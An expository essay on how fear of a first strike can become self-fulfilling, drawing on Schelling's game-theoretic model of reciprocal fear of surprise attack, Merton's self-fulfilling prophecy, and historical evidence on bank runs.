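# Self-fulfilling prophecies in nuclear deterrence: how expecting a first strike can cause one

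## First strikes, retaliation and the fear of being struck first

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It works when a government that might otherwise attack holds back because it expects retaliation. But if the leaders of one state believe that a nuclear attack on them is imminent, they may decide to attack first, and their preparations may convince the other side that it must do the same. Two states that both prefer peace could then go to war because each expected the other to start it.

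Such a belief would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the American sociologist Robert Merton coined in 1948 for a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it come true. The economist Thomas Schelling took up the nuclear case in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. He asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could increase a small initial chance of war. His first answer was that it could not if both sides are rational and know the dangers they face. Some further condition is needed, such as doubts on one side that the other cannot see, or a warning system that raises false alarms.

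### Why surviving weapons matter

A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war, usually aimed at the other side's ability to strike back. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. Deterrence depends on the second strike, because a government planning a first strike will try to destroy the weapons that could be used to retaliate. Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the United States deterred a Soviet attack through its ability to retaliate after one, and that the two countries' ability to obliterate each other did not deter anyone by itself.

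The number of weapons is therefore a poor measure of deterrence. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, since either force leaves about 200 for retaliation. The owner of the larger force also has a reason to launch it early, knowing that an enemy could hope to destroy 1,800 of the bombers in a surprise attack.

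Schelling compared the problem to a gunfight in the American West. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, but it wasn't certain that both would die, so shooting first gave an advantage. That advantage would disappear if both men could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim. By the same reasoning, a crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first, even if war seems likely.

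American planners in the 1950s worried mainly about the vulnerability of their own bases. In *Thomas C. Schelling*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2016) credited Schelling, his former mentor, with seeing that Soviet vulnerability was also dangerous to the United States, because Soviet leaders who feared losing their weapons might rush to use them.

### Four ways a war could begin

Different fears motivate pre-emptive attacks and preventive wars. A government attacks pre-emptively because it thinks the other side is about to attack. Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967 is the standard example. A government starts a preventive war because it expects a later war to be worse, even though it fears no imminent attack. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive in this sense, since its advocates were concerned with what Iraq might do with weapons in the future.

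*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, identifies two main considerations in deciding whether to attack first: how much a government would gain by striking first instead of second, and how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack. For Israel in 1967, the advantage looked large and the threat seemed certain, which made the choice relatively easy. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, war looked so much worse than the existing peace that even slight uncertainty about whether the Soviet Union would attack was a reason for the United States to hold back.

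An accidental war would begin without either government having decided to start one. No nuclear war has begun this way, but a 1958 incident suggested how one might. An American bomber lost a nuclear bomb over South Carolina, without causing a nuclear explosion. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked what would have happened if there had been a nuclear explosion and the Americans had mistaken it for a surprise attack. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign radio for the US government, recorded his remark in *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958).

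A government may launch an unprovoked surprise attack simply because it expects to gain, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait posed no military threat to Iraq.

These categories can be hard to distinguish in practice. In the winter of 1957–58, Soviet commentators complained that Western readers had mistaken Soviet military writing on forestalling a surprise attack for a call to preventive war. The difference matters here because pre-emption is where a mistaken fear of attack can most directly cause that attack. If one side wrongly thinks the other is about to strike and prepares to strike first, the other side has good reason for alarm.

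### The householder and the burglar

The idea that fear can cause an attack is much older than nuclear weapons. The Greek historian Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Spartan fear of growing Athenian power, a motive closer to preventive war than to pre-emption. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that when people distrust one another and no common authority protects them, the reasonable way for each to stay safe is to act before the others do. Schelling wanted to know how fear on one side would increase fear on the other.

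In Schelling's opening example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the householder believes that he wants to shoot, and so expect the householder to fire in self-defence, which again gives him a reason to shoot first. The householder can reason the same way. Either man could therefore kill the other in self-defence, even though the other would have shot only in self-defence.

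Suppose two nuclear powers would each prefer peace to even a successful surprise attack. Neither then has a basic reason to start a war. But if war does come, each side is better off having struck first, so each feels a modest temptation to attack. That temptation is too small to cause an attack by itself. Schelling asked whether it could grow through repeated rounds of "he thinks we think he'll attack" until both sides found attack the better choice.

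Thomas Schelling accepted that people who sense an explosive situation may react violently, whether or not their reasoning is sound. He asked whether mutual fear could also lead two players to attack if they understood their predicament and calculated correctly. If so, clear thinking on both sides would offer no protection. Otherwise, mutual fear is only part of the explanation, and the rest must lie in some feature of the people, their information or their equipment that governments might be able to change.

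The problem can also arise between people who aren't enemies. Schelling pointed out that two business partners face it if either could run off with their joint funds. Even if each is only slightly tempted to steal, each may suspect that the other suspects him, and may take the money to avoid being left with nothing.

### The alarms of 1957 and 1958

Schelling wrote his paper between February and April 1958, when false alarms were a subject of public debate. The historian Benjamin Wilson recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) that a RAND group under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had studied the vulnerability of American bomber bases and concluded in 1956 that the best protection was to get the bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm.

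Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers, went on alert on 1 October 1957. Wilson writes that by that month its commander, General Thomas Power, was already placing up to a third of the bombers on fifteen-minute alert, but Power's own account shows that this was still a goal. In a letter of 21 October, he reported 129 aircraft on alert with 138 weapons (Strategic Air Command, 1957). The last of those in the United States would be in the air within two hours, and the first of those overseas within thirty minutes. Power also complained that he had no authority to use the weapons under any circumstances, and that a decision might take two hours to reach him. He argued that the alert would deter fully only if the response to a hostile act was "essentially automatic".

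The pressure to respond quickly soon increased. On 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, an expert panel presented a report to the National Security Council, which advised the president on defence and foreign policy. The panel's main concern in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, better known as the Gaither report, was that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended that the bombers be able to respond within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base.

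A force that has to leave this quickly must act on doubtful evidence, and some of that evidence will be wrong. To address this, Wohlstetter proposed a procedure known as "fail-safe", in which the bombers would fly to a set point and continue to their targets only if they received a further order. This reduced the risk that American crews would attack by mistake, but it did nothing to reassure a Soviet radar operator who saw the bombers coming. When Power explained the procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether Soviet leaders might be unsure what the flights meant and launch a nuclear attack.

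Soviet officials were making a similar argument in public. In November 1957 Khrushchev told an American interviewer that a bomber pilot might suffer a mental blackout, take a slight signal for an order and start a war by chance. At a press conference in Moscow the following April, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had taken off when meteorites and other objects appeared on radar screens. If Soviet bombers took off at the same moment, he said, the two fleets would sight each other over the Arctic, each would conclude that the enemy had attacked, and a nuclear war would follow. The crews would be in much the same position as the householder and the burglar, except that a false signal would have brought them there.

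It is hard to tell how far Soviet leaders believed in the danger. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service counted 249 Soviet radio commentaries on the bomber flights in the two weeks after Gromyko's formal protest of 18 April, against 119 in the previous 21 weeks. Soviet listeners at home heard only 15 of the 249, which suggests that the main aim was to turn foreign opinion against the flights. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union withdrew its complaint to the United Nations Security Council after a day's debate, facing a large majority against it. Still, Dulles, who had nothing to gain from Soviet propaganda, privately raised much the same possibility.

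Schelling followed these events as a newcomer to nuclear strategy. He had trained as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s and had built mathematical models of national income. His later articles on bargaining led RAND to invite him for the summer of 1957. In early 1958 he was on leave from Yale and living in London, where accidents involving American bombers had started a debate in Parliament and the press about unintended nuclear war.

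Wilson argues that Schelling's training in economics shaped his account of deterrence more than game theory did. Schelling's wording gives this argument some support, since he called the possible growth of fear a "multiplier" effect. In Keynesian economics, the multiplier measures how much national income grows after an initial rise in spending, as each person's spending becomes income that someone else then spends. Schelling was asking whether fear of attack could grow in a similar way.

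### How to read a payoff table

His first attempt at an answer nevertheless came from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It uses a simple two-by-two payoff table, which is easiest to learn from an example unrelated to war.

Suppose Ada and Ben keep shops on the same street, and each has to decide whether to open on Sunday. If both open, the street attracts many customers and each shopkeeper gains 3. If only one opens, few customers come and that shopkeeper gains 0. A shopkeeper who stays closed gains 1 from the day off, whatever the other does.

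| | Ben opens | Ben stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada opens** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Ada stays closed** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ada chooses the row and Ben chooses the column. The first number in each cell is Ada's payoff and the second is Ben's. Comparing the first numbers within a column shows Ada's best response to Ben's choice. If Ben opens, she gets 3 by opening and 1 by staying closed, so she should open. If Ben stays closed, she gets 0 by opening and 1 by staying closed, so she should stay closed. Comparing the second numbers within a row shows that Ben, too, does best by matching Ada's choice.

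A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. In this table, both shops opening is an equilibrium, and so is both staying closed. Ada and Ben each prefer that both open, but if both are in the habit of staying closed, neither gains by opening alone.

Usually Ada will not know what Ben is going to do. Let *p* be the probability, in her judgement, that he will open. Her expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, with each one weighted by its probability. For opening it is

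3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*.

Ada's expected payoff is 3*p* if she opens and 1 if she stays closed, where *p* is the probability she assigns to Ben opening. She therefore does better by opening if *p* is above one third and by staying closed if it is below. The payoffs set this threshold, but her best choice also depends on what she expects Ben to do.

Now suppose Ada hears that Ben has decided to stay closed this Sunday, and Ben hears the same about Ada. Neither story is true, but both shopkeepers believe them. Both stay at home, each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3, and on Monday each can point to the other's locked door as evidence that the story was right.

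## Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

Ada and Ben lose their Sunday trade because they believe a false story and make it true by acting on it. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, argued that the same thing happens to banks, to students before an examination and sometimes to nations. He started from a sentence by the sociologist W. I. Thomas, which he called the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People act on what they think is happening, and their actions have real effects even when their beliefs are wrong.

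A false belief can change what people do without becoming true. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge has closed will take a longer road, but the bridge stays open. Merton was interested in the special case where acting on the mistaken belief makes it true, as would happen if so many drivers stayed away that the council closed the bridge.

### The Last National Bank

Merton illustrated this with an invented example, the flourishing Last National Bank. One Wednesday in 1932, two dozen factory workers queue at its counters because they have heard a false rumour that the bank is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than its assets are worth. Other depositors see the queue and join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, and by the end of Thursday the Last National has failed.

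The depositors have made the rumour true by acting on it, which is what Merton meant by a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought the pattern peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He argued that people seldom learn from the experience because anyone who spread the rumour can point to the bank's locked doors as proof of having been right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error". He could say that the bank had been sound only because he had invented the example, whereas the depositors did not know whether it was sound.

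Merton briefly applied the idea to war. In his example, people in two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Their representatives grow apart, and each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Stocks of arms, raw materials and soldiers grow until the expectation of war helps to bring one about. Merton's quotation marks matter to his argument, because the same troop movement looks defensive to the government that orders it and offensive to the government that watches it. He named no actual war, and whether arms races have led to wars in this way is a historical question. His example unfolds more slowly than the one that worried Schelling, because neither nation expects an attack that night or has to decide within minutes.

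Most of the essay concerns racial discrimination in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers, shut out of unions and many other jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists cited this as evidence for the exclusion. Merton argued that they had reversed cause and effect, and pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun admitting Black members. The sociologist Federico Brandmayr (2023), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, notes that Merton chose a magazine for general readers because he wanted the idea to affect public life.

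### What counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Merton's definition leaves room for doubtful cases. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened it by requiring two things. The first is a causal sequence in three steps:

1. X believes that Y has some characteristic.
2. X therefore behaves in a certain way.
3. Because of that behaviour, Y comes to have the characteristic.

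Y must really change. If X merely goes on seeing what X expected to see, the belief has not fulfilled itself.

To check the sequence, Biggs asks what would have happened if X had believed something else. If the outcome would have been the same, the belief did not cause it. A bank that has lost its money on bad loans will fail whatever its depositors think. This test also raises a difficulty for Merton's main example. White officials gave Black children inferior schooling and said that the children were less intelligent, but Biggs suspects that this belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, persuading the officials that the children were equally intelligent would not have produced equal schools. The same test applies to a government that says it attacked because it feared attack. If it would have attacked anyway, for territory or some other gain, its fear did not cause the attack.

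Biggs's second requirement is that at least some of the people involved mistake the direction of cause, thinking that their belief reflected facts it actually helped to create. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, and the expectation keeps coming true. Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the drivers understand what is happening and switch sides when they reach France. Merton's depositors do not realize that their own withdrawals are closing the bank. As a rough test, Biggs asks whether the outcome would change if someone explained the process to the people caught up in it.

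He also replaced Merton's word "false" with "false or arbitrary", because sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to get wrong. Suppose police officers think an unruly crowd is violent and charge it, and the crowd fights back. Before the charge, the crowd may not have been definitely peaceful or violent. But if it would have gone home had the police held back, the officers' belief was arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have led the crowd to behave differently. Similarly, a government's leaders in a crisis may not have decided whether to attack. A rival who expects an attack is then not exactly wrong, but may provoke one by acting on that expectation.

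### Reactive conflict

The police charge is an example of what Biggs calls reactive conflict, in which X attacks Y because it believes Y is aggressive, and Y attacks in return. Y does not have to share X's belief or even know about it, because X's attack changes what is sensible for Y to do. In the table below, X and Y are two states, and Y had no plan to attack.

| Step | What happens | What X's leaders think happens |
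|---|---|---|
| 1 | X's leaders come to believe that Y is aggressive | They recognise an aggression that was there already |
| 2 | X attacks Y | X defends itself |
| 3 | Y attacks X because X attacked | Y attacks X because Y is aggressive |

A prediction that an enemy will launch a nuclear first strike can fulfil itself only if the country making the prediction does not attack first. Suppose the leaders of country X expect country Y to strike first, so they put their bombers in the air. Y's leaders might take this for the start of an attack and strike first, as X's leaders predicted. If X's leaders instead attack at once, Y's response is a second strike. X's leaders may take it as proof of Y's hostility, but their own attack has prevented the first strike they predicted. The vaguer belief that war is coming is easier to fulfil, because a first strike by either side is enough.

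One of Biggs's explanations for why people act on such a belief without waiting for better evidence is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a depositor has $1,000 in a bank, and withdrawing it would cost her $10 in lost interest and time. If the rumour is true and she waits, she loses the full $1,000. If she believes the bank is about to fail with probability π, waiting has an expected cost of 1,000π dollars, so she does better to withdraw whenever π is above 1 per cent. She can therefore be right to withdraw even if she thinks the rumour is almost certainly false. She also can't safely wait for more information, because the bank may run out of cash first.

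The same reasoning applies to the police if charging a harmless crowd does them less harm than letting a violent one get out of hand. It applies less easily to nuclear weapons. A government that attacks by mistake starts a nuclear war that nobody else intended, and it will suffer retaliation unless it destroys most of the other side's weapons. Its threshold belief, the probability of being attacked above which attacking becomes the better choice, should therefore be far higher than the depositor's 1 per cent. The threshold falls if a first strike can disarm the enemy, and warning times of a few minutes leave the government less chance to find out whether its fear is justified. The vulnerable bombers of the 1950s created both conditions.

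Biggs gives two further reasons why people act on unfounded beliefs. One party may have so much power over another that nobody can contradict the stronger one, as when interrogators torture a prisoner until he confesses. Or someone may benefit from spreading the belief. A politician can cynically provoke a foreign state, and Biggs still counts the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy if the public believes that the other side attacked without provocation. In that case the public misunderstands what happened but the politician does not, so correcting the politician's beliefs would achieve nothing.

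### When a rumour can close a sound bank

Bank runs are the standard example of the self-fulfilling prophecy, and one of the few where researchers can look for the effect in records of thousands of cases. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) organises the evidence using a model that gives the conditions under which a run could bring down a solvent bank.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. Its assets are $10 million in cash and $100 million in loans. Let θ be the value of the loans, as a share of that $100 million, if the bank stays open until borrowers repay. If withdrawals exhaust the cash, the bank has to close, and the official who winds it up gets only 80 per cent of what the loans would otherwise bring in.

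If nobody runs, the bank can pay everyone as long as

10 + 100θ ≥ 90, which means θ ≥ 0.8.

If there is a run, the first depositors in the queue take the $10 million and the bank still owes $80 million. It can pay that in full only if

0.8 × 100θ ≥ 80, which means θ ≥ 1.

In general, if a bank has deposits *D*, cash *C* and loans *L*, and closing it destroys a share ρ of the loans' value, the two thresholds are (*D* − *C*)/*L* and (*D* − *C*)/((1 − ρ)*L*).

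If θ is below 0.8, the bank is insolvent and will fail with or without a run. If θ is 1 or above, depositors who wait will get all their money even if everyone else withdraws, so they have no reason to run. A run can be self-fulfilling only between these values. At θ = 0.9, for example, the bank has $100 million to meet $90 million of deposits, so everyone is repaid in full if everyone waits. If the others run, closure reduces the value of the loans to $72 million while the bank still owes $80 million, and those who waited lose a tenth of their money. Waiting and running are therefore both equilibria, as opening and staying closed were for the two shopkeepers.

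The depositors in this model know exactly what the loans are worth. They may all agree that the bank is sound and still run, each because the others are running. Economists call this a self-fulfilling run, but nobody in it has mistaken cause for effect, so it fails Biggs's second requirement. Explaining the process to the depositors wouldn't necessarily stop them. Schelling's two rational sides also know the dangers they face, which makes them an awkward case for Biggs's definition.

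### What happened to real banks

The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that self-justifying runs had destroyed many solvent American banks in the Great Depression. Friedman's best-known example was the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930. He described it as a perfectly good bank. As Correia and colleagues recount, later scholars found that it had lent heavily on property in a falling market, made loans to insiders and fraudulently hidden its weakness. Bank examiners had known of the problems well before the run.

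Studies of whole panics also gave rumour a smaller role than Merton had. Biggs identifies the Chicago panic of June 1932 as the setting of Merton's Last National Bank. In *Contagion and Bank Failures During the Great Depression*, Calomiris and Mason compared the banks that failed in that panic with those that survived. At least six months earlier, the failing banks already differed from the survivors in their share prices and the interest they paid on their debts. Calomiris and Mason concluded that these banks failed because they were weaker when asset values fell, and that cooperation among Chicago's solvent banks helped prevent unwarranted failures.

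In the panic of 1893, many of the banks that suspended withdrawals later reopened. Biggs reports that the reopened banks' finances before the panic were indistinguishable from those of banks that never had to suspend, which suggests that runs hit sound banks. Carlson (2008), in *Causes of Bank Suspensions in the Panic of 1893*, found that real economic shocks largely determined which parts of the country had panics, but that within a locality either insolvency or a shortage of cash could cause one. Biggs concluded that runs could force sound banks to suspend payments, but that there was little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail.

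Later work largely supports him, though Merton's mechanism still explains a real share of the failures. Correia and colleagues studied national (federally chartered) banks that failed between 1865 and 1934. On average, a failed bank's assets covered only 75 per cent of its debts, which suggests that most were insolvent before any run began. To estimate how many failures were runs on solvent banks, the economists counted banks that had lost a substantial part of their deposits but whose assets would have covered their debts if they had not failed. Such runs made up 8 per cent of failures before federal deposit insurance if failure itself destroys none of a bank's value, and 22 per cent if it destroys a fifth. The Depression is a partial exception, because more banks failed at its height than their earlier accounts would have predicted, and examiners blamed cash shortages more often than in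 other periods.

Studies of failed banks miss the runs that banks survived. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. In 2,074 of them, slightly more than half, the bank did not fail. Among national banks, a run raised the chance of failure within the year by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth and by about 10 points for the strongest. The 10-point figure is probably too high, because some banks that looked strong were hiding losses.

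The 53 runs that newspapers traced to false information or confusion are the closest to Merton's parable. Depositors ran on the First National Bank of Minneapolis after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis and reported that it had suspended payments. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered outside the Merchants National Bank to see a famous boxer deposit his money. People mistook the crowd for a run, which started a real one. These runs raised the chance of failure by 11 percentage points, compared with 40 for other runs. For the strongest third of banks, the estimated increase was zero, although a sample of 53 can't rule out occasional exceptions. Banks that failed after a false rumour were often already in trouble. A rumour closed the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, in 1924, but examiners then judged all its assets doubtful, and depositors recovered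 only 29 per cent of their money.

Sound banks survived partly because they could show that the rumour was wrong. They paid depositors openly, had cash delivered in view of the queue or borrowed from other banks. If that failed, they could suspend payments while examiners checked the books, and then reopen. Rival nuclear powers have fewer such remedies. They keep much of the relevant information secret, no outside authority can make both of them wait, and a government can't undo a nuclear attack, whereas a depositor can return money to the bank. We therefore can't directly estimate from bank runs how often fear would lead to war, but they are a reason to look at how vulnerable each side is before the rumour starts. A state whose weapons would survive an attack can wait, much as a strong bank can keep paying its depositors.

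### Prophecies that defeat themselves

A prediction can also prompt behaviour that prevents it from coming true. Merton mentioned this only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy"; a plainer term is self-defeating prophecy. If bankers hear that a sound bank is about to run out of cash and lend it enough to stay open, the prediction fails because they believed it. Whoever made the prediction then looks foolish, the reverse of what happens in the reign of error.

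Fear of a first strike can prevent one in this way if it leads a government to protect its bombers instead of preparing to launch them at the first alarm.

Merton's remedy for a self-fulfilling prophecy was to abandon the belief that had started it, but he did not think people could do this just by deciding to. Good will, he wrote, "cannot be turned on and off like a faucet", and he expected little from educational campaigns, since teachers often shared their pupils' prejudices. He hoped instead to change the institutions that gave people reason to act on the belief. In his account, depositors stopped panicking once the federal government insured their deposits and passed other banking laws. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the years around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the reforms.

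Those figures probably overstate how much deposit insurance helped, because many of the earlier banks were insolvent and insurance cannot make bad loans good. But insurance did change how depositors behaved. According to Correia and colleagues, the average failing bank lost 14 per cent of its deposits just before failure in the period without federal insurance, and about 2 per cent in the period with it.

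Merton's other evidence came from a housing project in Pittsburgh where half the families were Black and half were white. Only one in 25 white residents had expected race relations to go smoothly, while one in five had expected serious trouble. Three-quarters of the most apprehensive later said that the races got along fairly well. Merton credited the way the project was set up and run with keeping their fears from becoming self-fulfilling.

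Even so, people may disagree about which belief causes the harm. Brandmayr describes a dispute that followed the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The sociologist Lewis Killian surveyed police officials for the state of Florida and found that more than three-quarters expected riots if schools desegregated, and that half doubted they could contain the violence. Killian warned that this pessimism could be self-fulfilling, since officers who expected to fail would make less effort to keep order, and the state used his report to argue for gradual change. Norman Rosenberg, a polling expert advising the other side, replied that the officials were predicting disaster in the hope of preventing desegregation, and that the Court would be fulfilling a different kind of prophecy if it believed them and delayed. Soviet warnings about American bomber flights invited the same suspicion.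 The Florida dispute was never settled. The Court allowed gradual change, and Killian later wrote that the peace that followed had left his prediction untested.

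## Schelling's game: when fear leads two rational sides to attack

The two sides in Schelling's problem understand their predicament, unlike Merton's depositors. In chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints his 1958 paper, Schelling looked for a game in which their fear of each other would still raise the chance of an attack. His first game led to war in some cases and peace in others, but fear did not grow in any of them.

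### "He thinks I think"

An obvious way to start is to give every suspicion its own probability. Let P₁ be the chance, in the householder's judgement, that the burglar simply prefers to shoot. Let P₂ be the chance that the burglar thinks the householder prefers to shoot, P₃ the chance that the burglar thinks the householder thinks the burglar prefers to shoot, and so on. If any one of these would make the burglar fire, the overall chance that he fires is

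1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Each bracket is the chance that one of his reasons is missing, and he holds his fire only if all of them are missing.

Schelling rejected this approach because no rule generates the series. P₁ and P₂ do not determine P₃, so the householder has to guess each term afresh, for as long as his time and stamina allow. His guesses would also determine whether fear grows, which the model was supposed to explain. If every term is 5 per cent, the overall chance is 23 per cent after five terms and 64 per cent after twenty. If the first term is 5 per cent and each later one is half the one before, the total never reaches 10 per cent.

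One could design a game that fixes every term, for instance by spinning a roulette wheel to decide which player learns what about the other. Schelling doubted that such a special game would explain much about the general problem. He wanted to start from a few known numbers and let each side's expectations follow from the other's.

### The payoffs and the threshold

Two sides, North and South, each decide whether to attack or hold back without knowing the other's decision. Peace is worth 1 to each side and simultaneous attack is worth 0. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets *h*, the first-strike advantage, and its victim gets −*h*. Schelling set *h* at 0.5.

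| | South attacks | South holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **North attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **North holds back** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Because *h* is below 1, peace is better than even a successful surprise attack. If *h* were above 1, each side would do better to attack no matter what the other did, and fear would not be needed to explain the war. The 0 for simultaneous attack represents an even chance of winning or losing, but both sides still lose the whole value of peace.

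Suppose North thinks that South will attack with probability *p*. If North attacks, it gets 0 when South attacks too and *h* when South holds back, so its expected payoff is *h*(1 − *p*). If North holds back, it gets −*h* when South attacks and 1 when South does not, which gives −*hp* + (1 − *p*). Attacking is better when

*h*(1 − *p*) > −*hp* + (1 − *p*).

The term −*hp* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *h* > 1 − *p*, or

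*p* > 1 − *h*.

The threshold belief is therefore 1 − *h*, which is 0.5 in Schelling's example. North would attack once it put the danger above 10 per cent if *h* were 0.9, but only above 90 per cent if *h* were 0.1.

The table has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. If North is sure that South will hold back, *p* is 0 and North holds back. If North is sure that South will attack, *p* is 1 and North attacks. South reasons in the same way, so joint peace and joint attack each confirm the expectation that led to them, as opening and staying closed did for the two shopkeepers. Both sides prefer peace, but neither can move from joint attack to peace alone, because a side that holds back while the other attacks gets −0.5 instead of 0.

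### Adding a known chance of attack

Schelling then assumed that if both sides can see that joint peace is the best outcome for both, they will trust each other to choose it. He also gave each side a fixed chance of attacking even when it should hold back. He called this an "irrational" attack, although the cause might be a mistaken launch, or a government that prefers a surprise attack to peace, contrary to the table.

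Both sides know both of these chances, and each knows that the other knows. Schelling assumed this, even though uncertainty makes people afraid, because he wanted to find out whether a known danger would create further danger as each side worried about the other's worries. If the two sides had to guess each other's chances, they would also have to guess each other's guesses, and the endless series would return.

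Suppose each side has a 0.2 chance of irrational attack and both decide to hold back. The chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that North alone attacks is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the chance that South alone attacks is the same, and the chance that both attack is 0.04. North's expected payoff is

0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.16 × (−0.5) + 0.04 × 0 = 0.64.

If North decides to attack while South decides to hold back, South still attacks irrationally one time in five, so North achieves surprise only 80 per cent of the time and its payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same method gives the other payoffs in the table below, where North's payoff again comes first. The column headings show each side's chance of irrational attack.

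| What the sides decide | Neither has any | North 0.2, South 0.2 | North 0.2, South 0.8 | North 0.8, South 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| North attacks, South holds back | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| North holds back, South attacks | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.4 | −0.4, 0.4 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 0.64, 0.64 | −0.14, 0.46 | 0.04, 0.04 |

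If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, joint restraint is still the best outcome for both, so neither chooses to attack. There is still a 36 per cent chance that at least one of them attacks irrationally, but that chance would be the same if neither had thought about the other's fears.

When South's chance of irrational attack rises to 0.8, North does better to attack whatever South decides. If South attacks, North gets 0 by attacking and −0.4 by holding back. If South holds back, North gets 0.1 by attacking and −0.14 by holding back. South would still prefer to hold back if North did, since that would give it 0.46 instead of 0.4. But South can see that its own chance of irrational attack has given North a reason to attack, so it decides to attack too, only in self-defence, and gets 0 instead of −0.1.

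If each side has an 80 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, each does better by deciding to attack, whatever the other decides, although both would do slightly better if both decided to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only a binding agreement could get both sides to hold back, and even then there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one would attack irrationally.

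### All or nothing

If both chances of irrational attack are below the threshold of 1 − *h*, both sides hold back and face only the danger they started with. If either chance is above it, both sides attack. As Schelling put it, the likelihood of attack either stays at its original level "or becomes certainty", so fear never raises it from, say, 20 per cent to 30 per cent.

Whether the two sides decide to attack depends only on the larger of their chances of attacking irrationally. Suppose North and South each have a 49 per cent chance of irrational attack. Neither decides to attack, although there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one will attack irrationally. Now suppose North's chance is zero and South's is 51 per cent. North decides to attack because South's chance is just over the threshold, South decides to attack because North will, and war is certain.

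A small change at the threshold can therefore greatly reduce both sides' payoffs. If North's chance stays at 0.2 and South's rises slowly, North's expected payoff is about 0.25 and South's is about 0.55 just before South's chance reaches 0.5. Just above 0.5, both payoffs drop to 0.

Schelling also worked out a case in which North's ability to surprise South harms them both. North's chance of irrational attack is 0.2 and South's is 0.6. If both decide to hold back, North's expected payoff is 0.12, but it could get 0.2 by attacking. South foresees this and attacks too, so both get 0. If North could not surprise South, it would get 0 by attacking, even if South held back, and 0.08 if both held back. North would then hold back, and South could safely do the same.

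Schelling had wanted the two sides' chances of attack to push each other upwards, but the game produced a pair of decisions instead. Wilson reports that Schelling had spent perhaps a hundred hours reading *Games and Decisions*, a new game theory textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that colleagues at RAND had recommended.

### Unequal payoffs and repeated turns

The threshold of 1 − *h* depends on the symmetrical payoffs in the example. In a footnote, Schelling gave a formula that covers any payoffs in which peace is better than a successful surprise attack and attacking is better than being surprised. If *P* is the chance that the other side will attack, holding back is better as long as

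*P* / (1 − *P*) < (peace − successful surprise) / (simultaneous attack − being surprised).

The top of the fraction on the right is what a side loses by attacking when the other would have held back, and the bottom is what it loses by holding back when the other attacks. With Schelling's payoffs the fraction is (1 − *h*)/*h*, which again gives a threshold of 1 − *h*.

For the bank depositor, the fraction is 10/990, which gives the 1 per cent threshold found earlier.

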